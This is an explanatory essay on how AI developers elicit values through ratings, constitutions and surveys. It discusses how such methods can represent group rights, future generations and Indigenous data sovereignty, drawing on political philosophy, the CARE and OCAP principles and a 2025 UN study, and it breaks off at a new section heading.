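# Representing collective and future-generation interests when eliciting values for AI systems

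## What eliciting values for an AI system involves, and whom it leaves out

Value elicitation means asking people what an AI system should do or value, through surveys, interviews or group deliberation, or by having them rate the system's answers. Developers do it because a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing, does not learn a settled way of behaving from that writing alone. Someone has to decide how it should handle a question about abortion or a request for a cruel joke, and then train it to respond that way. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical task of getting a system to act reliably on principles from the normative task of choosing those principles. Elicitation belongs to the normative task, but in practice the two overlap because the training method limits what kinds of answers developers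 can use.

Nearly all exercises to elicit values for AI systems question living individuals and combine their answers. This is sensible for many matters, but it works poorly when a group holds an interest collectively, as an Indigenous people does in its authority over its own ceremonies, or when the interest belongs to people not yet born.

### How people's values reach a model

The best-known way to elicit values for an AI system is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. People see a prompt with two answers from the model and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, so that its scores reproduce many people's choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developer trains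 the original model, by trial and error, to produce answers that score high.

The usual formula linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is short. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose 70 of 100 raters pick A. The best fit is the gap in scores at which the formula returns 0.7, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training will push the model towards A. The figure 0.85 doesn't show who the other 30 raters were, whether they had a reason in common, or how much they minded. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the method assumes everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function and differ only because of noise. When the raters are in fact diverse, fitting the model combines their preferences into one score, a step known as preference aggregation, in a way nobody can easily inspect.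 *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, warns that merging such signals into one reward model can erase minority perspectives.

Values can also enter an AI system through a written document. In constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle from the list and revises it, and the developer trains on the revisions. A feedback model then receives some of the principles and two answers, and the developer trains a reward model on its probability of choosing each answer instead of on a human rater's choice. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list with a long explanatory text for its model Claude. Claude uses that text to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses,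 and the company can train later models on both.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed wording, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company trains its models to follow the document and has published test scenarios for checking whether they do.

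Surveys and deliberations rarely affect a model directly. They inform the people who write the document or instruct the raters. When OpenAI released an earlier version of its Model Spec, it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 individuals each reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The results led to some changes, though the company conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a larger survey that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI.

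Ratings and constitutions are techniques for putting norms into an AI system, and they don't determine whose norms are used. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, complain that the literature often confuses the choice of technique with the choice of whose norms to use. A company could have three moral philosophers supply all the ratings, or let the whole affected public write the constitution, and the engineering would be much the same.

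### One living person at a time

Each rating or survey response comes from one person. Participants in a deliberation influence each other, but they usually still speak and vote as individuals. When developers report how widely they have consulted, they give the number of people consulted.

The written document is a partial exception, because its drafters can mention anyone they like. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and from users. The company forbids operators to turn the model against users' basic interests, and it also wants Claude's work to be good for society and the world. That last aim could cover a people or a generation not yet born, but their inclusion would depend on the drafters' judgement. Drafters can write down an interest that nobody has measured, but those who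 have the interest may get no chance to correct a misunderstanding of it.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* also describes dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These dialogues come closer to consulting a tradition than a user survey does. But knowing a tradition well does not give a scholar the authority to agree to anything on its behalf, and a dialogue need not establish who has that authority.

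### Three choices that come before any count

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (not the Kevin Baum who wrote with Steingrüber) gives the clearest account of what a developer must settle in advance. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) addresses proposals to have AI systems follow the aggregate ethical views of society. Baum objects that society has many possible aggregate views rather than one, and that which of them emerges depends on choices about standing, measurement and aggregation.

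In Baum's definition, a person has standing if their ethical views are included in the process. A slightly wider definition also covers people who hold no views yet, by giving a person standing if their interests count in the decision, whether or not they can take part. Baum's running example is a self-driving car. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing, even though the pollution from the fast driving they enjoy also affects everyone else. He cites research in which the energy a car used per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming, which is a large amount across the world's cars. Ordinary elections also routinely exclude people whose interests are affected, since about a quarter of living people are under 15 and cannot vote.

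Measurement concerns how the developer finds out what the included people think. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while a car that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy, and either result could be taken as her real view. The problem is worse for views about the future. Baum cites a review of 41 attempts to measure how heavily people discount later gains and losses against present ones. The annual rates ran from minus 6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of that spread comes from what the researchers asked about, but much of it seems to come from how they asked. People who cannot answer by any method need a proxy, someone who speaks for them but whom they did not choose.

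Aggregation combines the measured views into one. Giving each person one equal vote lets a majority override a minority every time. Weighting views by their strength requires a way to compare strength between people. Here Baum raises the issue of protected values, which a person refuses to trade against anything. If one respondent believes that nobody may ever pollute to excess and another that nobody may ever restrict driving, both views count as infinitely strong, in opposite directions. A developer can cap their strength, but this misrepresents what both people believe. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, shows that even with ordinary preferences, the same ballots can produce different winners under different rules.

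Putting these choices to a public vote leads to a regress. A developer who holds a vote on who has standing must first decide who receives a ballot, and that decision already answers the question. Baum calls this the issue of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and observes that in the United States and elsewhere women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The other two choices raise the same problem. To hold a vote on whether strong feelings should count more than weak ones, the developer must already have decided how to record the voters' feelings and how much weight to give them.

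Strong agreement among respondents does not solve this problem either. If every living adult agreed that future people do not count, that would show only that living adults agree. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of opinion among the people who could be sampled. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) makes a related point about the content of a population's views, arguing that strong support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just.

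What follows from this is disputed. Seth Baum thinks it largely undermines the appeal to society's views. Consulting the public can reduce how much designers impose their own ethics, but they still do so in these three places, so they might do as well to adopt an ethical position openly and defend it. Steingrüber and Baum see more merit in the democratic case. Since reasonable people disagree about ethics and nobody can prove who is right, a developer cannot justify its rules by showing that they are correct. The democratic hope is to justify them politically instead, as legitimate because everyone they affect had a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough on its own, and favour combining public input with expert judgement. The political justification extends only as far as participation does, so it is weakest for people who cannot take part. Somebody has to decide about their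 standing and give reasons for the decision.

### Preferences, interests, values and rights

Developers also need to know what they are collecting, since people use "human values" for several different things. Take a smoker in hospital.

A smoker's *preference* is a ranking of options, such as having a cigarette over going without. His *interest* is what is good for him, such as working lungs, whether he wants it or not. A *value* is something he holds to be good or bad in general and worth promoting. For example, he may believe that doctors should tell patients the truth even when it is unwelcome. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values in a way that a survey can use, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. A *right* is a claim that others must respect even where overriding it would do more good. Surgeons may not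 take one of his kidneys without his consent, however many patients would benefit.

Ratings collect preferences, and the other three have to be inferred from them or found out another way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence. People construct them from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can stand in for values but are a poor target in themselves. Gabriel lists ways in which this evidence misleads. People want things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had little hope or opportunity may reconcile himself to deprivation more easily than someone raised in comfort. A mild complaint from someone used to being ignored is therefore weak evidence that little is at stake.

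Interests do not settle the matter either. As Gabriel notes, stealing may be in my interest, but that does not entitle me to steal. Rights address this problem because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a larger total benefit. But Gabriel, following a common usage in philosophy, describes rights as claims that *individuals* hold against collectives. On that description, a people's claim to control its own ceremonies is a right only if it can be reduced to the separate claims of its members.

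### Two kinds of interest without a respondent

A collective right is held by a group as such, and no single member can exercise or waive it alone. For example, a woman may tell her own life story to anyone, but if her people's custodians decide together who may hear a certain ceremony, she cannot consent to its release by herself. A survey could therefore reach every member of a group without obtaining the group's decision. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we must always ask for whom a system is aligned, and he includes affected groups as well as affected individuals among the possible answers. Whether a group has interests beyond those of its members is contested, but the pipeline excludes such interests by default because it can record only individuals' answers.

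The difficulty is plainer with future people, because nobody can sample people who do not exist yet. Conitzer and colleagues start from the people a system will affect, and add in a footnote that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives. Future people are also among those a system will affect, and they are harder to ask than small children or animals.

One reply is that present preferences already reflect the interests of future people, because the living care about their descendants. Gabriel grants that this works to some extent, but he expects the concern to weaken as those people become more distant, and thinks it better to rest their claim on the fact that they matter too. Seth Baum is more pessimistic. He thinks parents look after their children's interests fairly reliably, but that people generally value future generations less than the present one, so a system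 that learned from the living alone would probably give those generations little consideration. He also worries that future people could be so numerous that, if each counted equally, their interests would overwhelm those of everyone now alive.

The two gaps need different remedies. A people exists now and can often answer through its own institutions, if the developer finds the right ones and accepts that the answer may be no. The unborn have no such institutions, so any answer will come from someone else.

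### An invented case

In an invented case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a developer must decide whether its model should retell a people's ceremonial stories, which by custom only certain persons may tell or hear. The decision affects 1,000 people. Four belong to the people whose stories they are, and each would lose 50 units if the model retold them. The other 996 are outsiders, and each would gain 1 unit. A unit measures how much better or worse off someone is, and it is the same size for everyone. If the model declines, all 1,000 stay at zero.

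These figures cover only individual living persons. They don't separately count what the people loses as a group when an outside company decides who hears its stories. The four members' 50 units may already include some of that loss, but it is unclear whether they include all of it. The figures also leave out members of the people born after the model has given its answer, who may find that the restriction no longer means anything, and outsiders born later who might have liked the stories.

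Whoever decides the case faces its questions in roughly this order. The first are whether the people has an interest of its own, what authority Indigenous peoples claim over this kind of material, and who may give the people's agreement if the developer needs it. The next is whom past public deliberations about AI values have counted in practice. The questions about future generations are what their interests are, who should speak for them, and how living people behave when experimenters ask them to play a future generation. The developer can then combine the claims and decide what to do about the stories, and must then work out how later people could reopen that decision.

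## Deciding whether a group has an interest of its own

The developer in the stories case still has to find out whether the four members' losses of 50 units each include everything the people would lose as a group, and whether combining the members' separate answers would give the group's answer. Philosophers have debated both questions for decades, mostly in terms of group rights, and their arguments provide some usable tests.

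One simple test is to ask who is wronged when somebody violates a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* separates rights that a group has as a group from rights that people have because they belong to one. If a librarian turns a student away from her university's library, she is wronged and can complain on her own. Some rights that a state gives only to a minority also belong to individuals. Each member of an Indigenous people may have a right to fish in certain waters, for example, whereas a right to self-government belongs to the people as a whole. If a model gives believers worse help than everyone else, each believer is wronged individually, and ordinary ratings can pick that up.

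### Raz's conditions for a collective right

Two theories of what a right is lead to different answers about groups. According to the choice theory, having a right means controlling whether someone else performs a duty, so only beings capable of choice can have one. According to the interest theory, a being has a right when some part of its well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who gave the interest theory its most widely used formulation, applied it to groups in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

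1. An interest of human beings justifies putting someone under a duty.
2. Individuals have that interest as members of a group, it is an interest in a public good, and the right is a right to that good because it serves them as members.
3. No single member's interest in the good would justify the duty by itself.

A public good, in this sense, is available to every member of the group and is not used up when one member enjoys it. The restriction on the stories fits this definition because, when the model follows it, all four members benefit at once and one member's benefit does not reduce another's. The third condition holds if one member's interest is not enough to oblige a developer to limit a product that 996 other people use, but the interests of all four together are.

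It is hard to say whether four members are enough. Raz thinks that numbers affect both whether a group has a right and how weighty the right is. If the developer added up units, the members' loss of 200 would fall well short of the outsiders' gain of 996, and a people would need at least 20 members losing 50 units each to outweigh it. A small people would then have a weak right just because it was small. Some theorists, including Denise Réaume, are unwilling to let rights depend on the sums that rights are supposed to limit. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would be odd to ignore the size of a linguistic minority when deciding whether the public must pay for services in its language. The burden of the duty probably matters too. Declining to retell a story is a much lighter burden than running a school system, so fewer people's interests should be enough to justify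 it.

Raz's test is also easier to pass than it looks, because a group can pass it without having a culture, a government or a history. The political philosopher Peter Jones imagines a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would not oblige the authorities to build them, but the interest of all pedestrians might. Jones concludes that people can jointly hold a right even if they have nothing in common except the interest behind it.

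### "Their" right or "its" right

Jones distinguishes two ideas of who holds a group right. In Jones's terms, a "collective" right is a claim that the members hold jointly and that none of them has separately. A "corporate" right belongs to the group as a single entity, whose moral standing does not reduce to that of its members. Many writers also use "collective" for corporate rights.

*Group rights and shared interests* compares joint holding to several people lifting heavy furniture, where each person's effort is necessary and only their combined effort is sufficient. The corporate idea fits a football club better. The club has an interest in winning, which may mean dropping a player. As a member, he shares that interest, even though he would rather play. Adding up what each player wants for himself would not produce the club's interest, because the members have that interest only by belonging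 to the club.

To tell a corporate right from a jointly held one, a designer can imagine that all the members have been replaced. The group would still hold a corporate right, just as people usually suppose that a nation keeps its claim to its territory over the centuries. A jointly held right would, strictly speaking, have a different set of holders each time a member was born or died. Jones thinks this makes little practical difference while the members' interests stay much the same. It could matter for the stories, though, because if today's four members license them to a developer, the corporate view makes it easier to explain why the agreement should bind members born later.

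Many liberals prefer the joint view because it doesn't treat the group as an entity separate from its members. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that this view is unstable. Suppose that one member's interest is too weak to justify a duty, but all the members' interests together are strong enough. If sharing creates a weightier, combined interest that is distinct from the members' own, the joint view has become the corporate view. If there is only more of the same interest, the right-holders look like ordinary individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that an interest can belong to individuals even when it is an interest in something they can only have together. This reply is convincing for a language or a ceremony, but less so for walkways, which a pedestrian could enjoy alone.

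This dispute matters less to the developer than one might expect. On both views, no member holds the right separately, so no member can waive it alone. On the joint view, there is nothing more to find out once every member has spoken fully about the shared good, but on the corporate view there might be.

### Goods that exist only if people share them

Réaume calls a good "participatory" if one person can enjoy it only because others enjoy it too. Friendship, team games and good parties are participatory. So is a living language, because its last speaker would have little use for it. Clean air reaches everyone in a town, but it is not participatory, because each person would benefit from it even if her neighbours did not.

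The value of a shared good, such as a language, is hard to measure one person at a time because it depends on what other people do. Suppose a survey asks one of four remaining speakers how much her language is worth to her. She may say a great deal if she assumes the other three will go on speaking it, and very little if she assumes they will stop. Both answers are honest, and questionnaires rarely tell people which assumption to make. Interviewing the other three doesn't solve the problem, since each of them has to guess about the rest. Asking about small steps separately causes another problem. A member might not mind an AI model telling one story to one outsider, and might give the same answer a thousand times, yet be appalled to find that everyone now knows the stories. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists, among the assumptions behind training a model on human rewards, that preferences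 are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", and the last two are plainly false for shared goods like these.

In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka (1998) describes what happens when a minority's language is available in primary school but every good job requires later education in the majority's language. Parents have a reason to send their children to majority-language schools from the start. Politicians then cite the low enrolment in minority-language schools as proof that most of the minority does not care about its language. But each family chose a school based on what it expected employers and other families to do, so the enrolment figures do not show whether those families would have preferred a society in which the language was worth learning.

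Réaume concludes that only groups can have rights to participatory goods. James Morauta objects that an individual could logically have one, such as a right to make his neighbours speak his language with him. Jones agrees that such rights are logically possible but says that a moral belief in people's equal standing rules them out. If a single citizen had a right to his nation's self-government, he would have a power over his compatriots' lives that they lacked. The same applies to a member who, acting alone, licenses her people's ceremonies to a developer. This reasoning also limits what the group may do, and Réaume does not think that a linguistic minority may force reluctant members to speak its language. The rights she has in mind are against outsiders, who must not interfere and may have to help.

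### When a council's answers do not add up

Suppose three of the four members sit as a council and agree on a rule that the model may retell a story if and only if it is already public and retelling it is harmless. They then judge one story as follows.

| Council member | Already public? | Harmless? | Therefore allow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
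| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for allowing the story and then refuses to allow it. This happens because different people make up the two majorities. A and B think the story is public, and A and C think it is harmless, but only A thinks both. Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that it can arise wherever people vote on connected questions, and call it the discursive dilemma. In a starker example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But all three employees vote against the purchase, because each rejects a different one of those premises.

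The developer's choice of question can therefore determine the answer. It gets a yes if it asks the council only about publicity and harm and works out the permission itself, but a no if it asks the council for permission. A developer that collects only ratings of finished answers will never notice the conflict, because ratings leave out the reasons.

Changing how votes are counted cannot remove the problem in general. List and Pettit considered procedures that meet three modest conditions: they accept any combination of rational individual judgments, treat all members alike and treat all questions alike. They proved that no such procedure can guarantee group judgments that cover every question, never contradict one another and include whatever follows from them.

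Every solution therefore has a drawback. The members can talk until their views converge. If A and C persuaded B that the story was harmless, the conflict would disappear, but nobody can guarantee this. They can give one person the authority to decide, but that treats members unequally. They can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, which here means allowing a story that two of the three want to withhold. Or they can require a larger majority and accept that they will sometimes have no view. For k connected questions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k always avoids contradictions. With three questions that is more than two thirds, which in a council of three means everyone. This council isn't unanimous on any of the three questions, so it would have no view on them.

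The dilemma shows that a group needs a procedure before it can have a coherent view, and that under some procedures its view on a question will differ from that of most members. In later work List and Pettit argue that organised groups such as churches and states can be agents, with attitudes that depend on their members' attitudes but do not reduce to them. A group with a view still may not have an interest. Three raters hired yesterday could fill in the same table, but they would have no shared good to protect. The dilemma also does not show whether the council ought to allow the story. Since the procedure can decide the outcome, a developer that chooses it for the council partly makes the council's decision.

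### The individualist case

Individualists argue that only individual people can be harmed. The philosopher Jan Narveson denies that groups literally decide, value or reason about anything. When an outsider profanes a ceremony, its custodian may grieve and her nephew may feel ashamed, but individualists see no further harm to the group itself. Michael Hartney states the underlying principle that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and that groups have value only through what they contribute to those lives. A developer that counted a loss to "the people" in addition to each member's loss would, on this argument, be counting the same harm twice.

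One can accept all of this and still believe in group rights, because jointly held rights rest only on persons' interests. Some defenders of the corporate view, including List and Pettit and the legal theorist Dwight Newman, also agree that individual well-being is what ultimately matters. Newman infers that a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests. The argument does weaken Miodrag Jovanović's view that a group can have value apart from any contribution to its members' well-being, but a developer can protect the stories without adopting that view. The warning about double counting still holds, so anyone who counts a separate loss to the people as a group should be able to say whose life it makes worse and why the members' own figures leave it out. Harm to members not yet born might be such a loss.

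A more practical objection is that members' preferences already include the group's good. If the four treasure their ceremonies, they will say so, and their answers produce the 50 units. Kymlicka's *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* sets out a liberal individualist view on which, if members stop caring about a practice, the community has no independent interest in keeping it and no right to stop individuals from changing it. Outsiders who overrode the members' answers to protect the culture would be preserving it against the wishes of the only people who live in it.

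Kymlicka's 1998 article contains the best reply. A state can respect every individual right of a minority's members and still strip the minority of power by encouraging settlers to outnumber it, redrawing internal boundaries or choosing the official language. After the Revolution, France's rulers divided the country into 83 departments and deliberately split up the historical regions of the Basques and Bretons. This took away the Bretons' means of acting together without having to take away any Breton's individual rights. Something similar happens when a developer counts the four members as part of an affected population of 1,000. All four can answer the survey, but they will lose any vote in which the outsiders disagree with them.

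Members of majorities are attached to shared goods too. Kymlicka imagines the United Nations voting, freely and democratically, to merge the Americas into a single Spanish-speaking state. He knows of no English-speaking Canadians or Americans who would accept the result. But his argument shows only that members' preferences are poor evidence when outsiders have set the options. If members had fair options and still gave up a practice, it would be hard to argue that they needed it.

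The most serious worry is that outsiders who recognise a group's rights may help a conservative elite dominate everyone else in it, including women, who may well be the majority. People do not choose to be born into an ethnic or cultural group and often cannot easily leave it. In response, Kymlicka supports external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the wider society, but is reluctant to allow internal restrictions, which limit what its own members may do.

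The legal scholar Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. Kymlicka's example of a harmless protection is land that a tribe owns in common so that outsiders cannot buy it up. Halley points out that most members then own no land, and a poor member cannot sell or lease her share and move away. She also discusses the Santa Clara Pueblo, whose membership rules admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. This put pressure on women's choice of husband. In the stories case, the model's refusal keeps the ceremonies from outsiders, but also from a member whom custom forbids to hear them.

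Halley's criticism is a good reason to judge a protection by its effects on members, whatever its purpose. If the model only declines to tell the stories, a member can still question the custom, ask an elder to make an exception, or leave. If the people's leaders also wanted the model to avoid discussing whether the custom was fair, or to report which members had asked about it, they would be using the model to control members. An interest in keeping the ceremonies from outsiders does not justify that. Liberals disagree about how much more to demand of groups. According to Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, some ask only for basic civility, Chandran Kukathas adds that dissenters must be free to leave, and Kymlicka wants groups to respect basic liberties and equality between the sexes. Kukathas thinks a legal right to leave is enough, but Susan Okin argues that women can be unable to use such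 a right unless the state also acts against the practices that hold them back. How much say dissenters should have in the people's decision is a question about consent.

Refusing to recognise a group's authority also has dangers. Majorities have abolished minorities' own ways of consulting and deciding on the grounds that they were undemocratic. Kymlicka notes that until 1960, Canadian law gave Indians the vote only if they renounced their Indian status, and with it any claim to take part in Aboriginal self-government. He concludes that self-governing minorities, like all other governments, need institutional checks to protect their members.

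### Three kinds of group

An organised people has recognised ways of reaching a decision, which may look nothing like an election. It can have rights on either theory, because it can make choices and its members share goods that they can have only together. The developer should put its question to the people's own institutions and treat a survey of members as background. Many Indigenous peoples are organised in this way and also claim specific authority over data about them.

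A community without a governing body may have just as much at stake as one that has one. The speakers of a minority language scattered across several cities share a participatory good, but nobody can give or refuse permission on their behalf. Adina Preda, who holds the choice theory, allows rights only to groups with collective decision procedures, so the speakers would have individual rights at most, but an interest theorist can say that they hold a right jointly. A developer can learn from interviews and group discussions what the shared good is and what would damage it, but neither these nor a convenient spokesman can provide the community's permission. Such communities also have vague boundaries, and sceptics warn that outsiders who grant a group rights may be creating the group they believe they have found. Sometimes a community lacks a governing body because a state destroyed the one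 it had, so not having one is weak evidence that nobody wanted one.

A statistical category is a group only because a researcher has defined it as one. The philosopher Peter French gives the example of middle-income earners, whose rights and responsibilities are just those of the individuals in the category. The usual methods work well here. A developer can learn what people aged 25 to 34 think from a large enough sample of them, and there is nobody else to ask. Members of a category may still have a joint claim to something, as Jones's pedestrians do, but each of them can say what a safe walkway is worth to her without guessing whether the others will use it. It is a mistake to treat a people as a category by recruiting a few respondents who say they belong to it and reporting that the people has been consulted.

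The people in the stories case is organised, because it has a council and a custom about who may tell the stories. If the council dissolved, the people would have no governing body and the developer would have nobody to ask for permission, but retelling the stories could harm the members as much as before.

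## What Indigenous data sovereignty requires of AI developers

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claimed right of Indigenous peoples to govern data that are about them, come from them or affect them. It is the most developed system of collective authority over data, with written rules, organisations that promote them and some working AI tools. A developer that accepts a people's collective interest in its stories can use those rules to work out what it owes that people at each stage of building a model.

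The term "Indigenous data sovereignty" adapts one from cloud computing, where data sovereignty means that a country's law applies to data stored on its territory. Sapignoli and Hudson explain in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Indigenous version puts data under the laws and customs of the people they come from, wherever the data are stored. A company therefore cannot meet a Māori claim just by building a data centre in New Zealand. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024) argue that Indigenous peoples govern themselves and so are not "stakeholders or interest groups" in data sharing. On this view, a developer that consults a people alongside charities and trade associations has misunderstood its claim.

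### From the UN Declaration to the CARE principles

Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty base their claim on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration affirms the rights to self-determination and to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. None of its articles is specifically about data, so advocates derive a right over data from these broader rights.

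In 2015 a workshop brought together Indigenous scholars and advocates from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and it led to a book, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Towards an Agenda* (2016), edited by Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, a 2018 workshop in Botswana, which also included delegates from Africa and Latin America, then produced the CARE principles. These appeared in September 2019, the same year that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, the movement's international body, began. Hudson co-wrote the principles and co-founded the alliance, so this account is partly an insider's history.

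CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *Collective benefit* means that a people should gain as a group from the use of its data. If a company trains a speech recogniser on a community's recordings, it usually keeps the product and sells access to it. Under this principle, even if the company paid each speaker an hourly fee, it would also owe the community something the community values, such as free use of the tool or money for language teaching.

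*Authority to control* means that the people decides whether and how others use the data. In the stories case, the outsiders could pay the four members 200 units, covering their whole loss, and still be 796 ahead. With authority to control, the people can turn this offer down, even though a developer that cared only about benefit might think it settled the matter.

*Responsibility* means that whoever uses the data should be able to show how their work supports the people's self-determination, and should help the people develop their own expertise. For a developer, this means staying in contact after receiving the data and making someone at the company responsible for answering the people's questions. *Ethics* concerns harms and benefits as the people themselves judge them, including those from later uses. A company that obtained recordings to make a dictionary would have to go back to the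 people before using the recordings to imitate the speakers' voices.

### Canadian, Sámi and Māori rules

Several Indigenous peoples have their own rules for data. First Nations in Canada use OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which is older than CARE. Under OCAP, a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns her personal information. OCAP includes possession, meaning physical custody, because an owner who does not hold the data has to rely on the goodwill of whoever does. CARE has no separate requirement for possession. A developer could respect possession by training on computers that the First Nation controls, but not by keeping the only copy of the data and promising to use it responsibly.

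In 2024 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations, adopted principles on ownership of and access to Sámi data. The principles build on CARE and are meant to let the Sámi and their representative institutions control data they have helped to produce. That wording covers an interview with a reindeer herder, but perhaps not a tourist's blog post about herding, although both may end up in training data.

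Māori data experts designed the Māori Data Governance Model for New Zealand's public service. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a system of collective authority and stewardship with obligations to current and future generations. Decisions belong with the Māori collective at the appropriate level, such as an iwi (a tribe) or a hapū (a subgroup of an iwi).

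The Māori approach treats data as a taonga, or treasured possession. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes the work of Amber Craig, a Māori technologist who regards information as something to steward rather than own. This could matter in a negotiation because a guardian, unlike most owners, may have no right to sell, so a developer that offers to buy a dataset outright may be asking for something nobody can give.

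### The UN study of 2025

The fullest official statement of these claims is *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025, A/HRC/60/66), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council. The document defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge, in any format, that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Its examples include language, culture, genetic data and the environment.

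This definition is so wide that it could cover rainfall measurements from a people's territory or a newspaper report about a council election. The Expert Mechanism distinguishes data explicitly about Indigenous peoples from data that include them or affect them indirectly, and accepts that the same rights cannot apply to every kind of data. But it offers no test for which rights apply to which data.

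The study also extends Indigenous sovereignty to algorithmic models and AI systems. On this view, a people whose recordings made a speech model possible would have a claim over the model as well as the recordings. The claim is harder to apply to a general language model. If one people's writings made up a millionth of the training text, control over the whole model would be out of proportion and would conflict with the similar claims of every other people whose writings were included. A claim over what the model does with that people's knowledge is easier to defend.

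The Expert Mechanism distinguishes data sovereignty, which only Indigenous peoples can exercise, from data governance, which is the rules, structures and checks through which a people controls its data. Companies and governments can adopt such governance. A developer can therefore follow a people's rules but cannot decide for that people what the rules should be.

The study's recommendations, known as Advice No. 18, call on states and private companies to recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over their data. Anyone who collects, holds or processes such data should implement Indigenous data governance, including when generative AI uses the data. Work on AI should also respect free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, beforehand and with full information. The Advice recommends that companies apply a people's own rules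 where they exist and otherwise use CARE as the basis for cooperation. It also recommends that states and businesses invest in Indigenous-led AI projects.

None of this binds companies, because the Expert Mechanism can only advise and the Declaration it relies on is not a treaty. A 2025 United Nations draft resolution merely takes note of the study and encourages states to consider implementing its advice. The final study is also milder than the May draft, because it omits a sentence calling for strict regulations that would require AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data.

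### Collecting data and training a model

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster and charity in the far north of New Zealand that works to revitalise the Māori language. It is a useful comparison for larger developers because it built its own speech tools under its own rules. According to the Expert Mechanism, other broadcasters, mainly Indigenous radio stations, can upload their material to one of its AI tools.

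Most large developers begin by scraping, or automatically copying, text, images and sound from the internet. In July 2026 the Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva, and the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus complained in its statement, *EMRIP19* (2026), that Indigenous languages, oral histories, faces and community data were already being scraped without the peoples' knowledge or consent. If a station puts an elder's recording online so that her community can hear it, that doesn't show that anyone agreed to its use in training a model.

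Under the principles, a developer would need permission before copying such material and would have to accept a refusal. A United Nations article (2026) suggests that institutions ask who defines the categories in a dataset, who stores and interprets it, who benefits from it and who can say no. It also accepts that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud, so it did not need to scrape data, and the speakers knew what the recordings were for.

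Collecting data can also do harm when the data do not look like cultural knowledge. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues discussed AI at its April 2026 session, where a study by its former chair, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, drew attention to drones, satellites and mapping tools. Mongabay reports that these can help a community detect illegal mining or logging, but can also reveal the location of sacred sites if their operators do not consult the community first.

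Permission to keep a recording in an archive does not include permission to train a model on it. The timing of consent matters more here than in ordinary research, because an archivist can delete a file, whereas training spreads the file's influence across the model's parameters, and developers cannot reliably remove it without training the model again. A people that learns of the training only afterwards has therefore lost much of its power to refuse. Te Hiku trains its own models, so it does not have to hand the recordings to anyone else.

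### Feedback, testing and release

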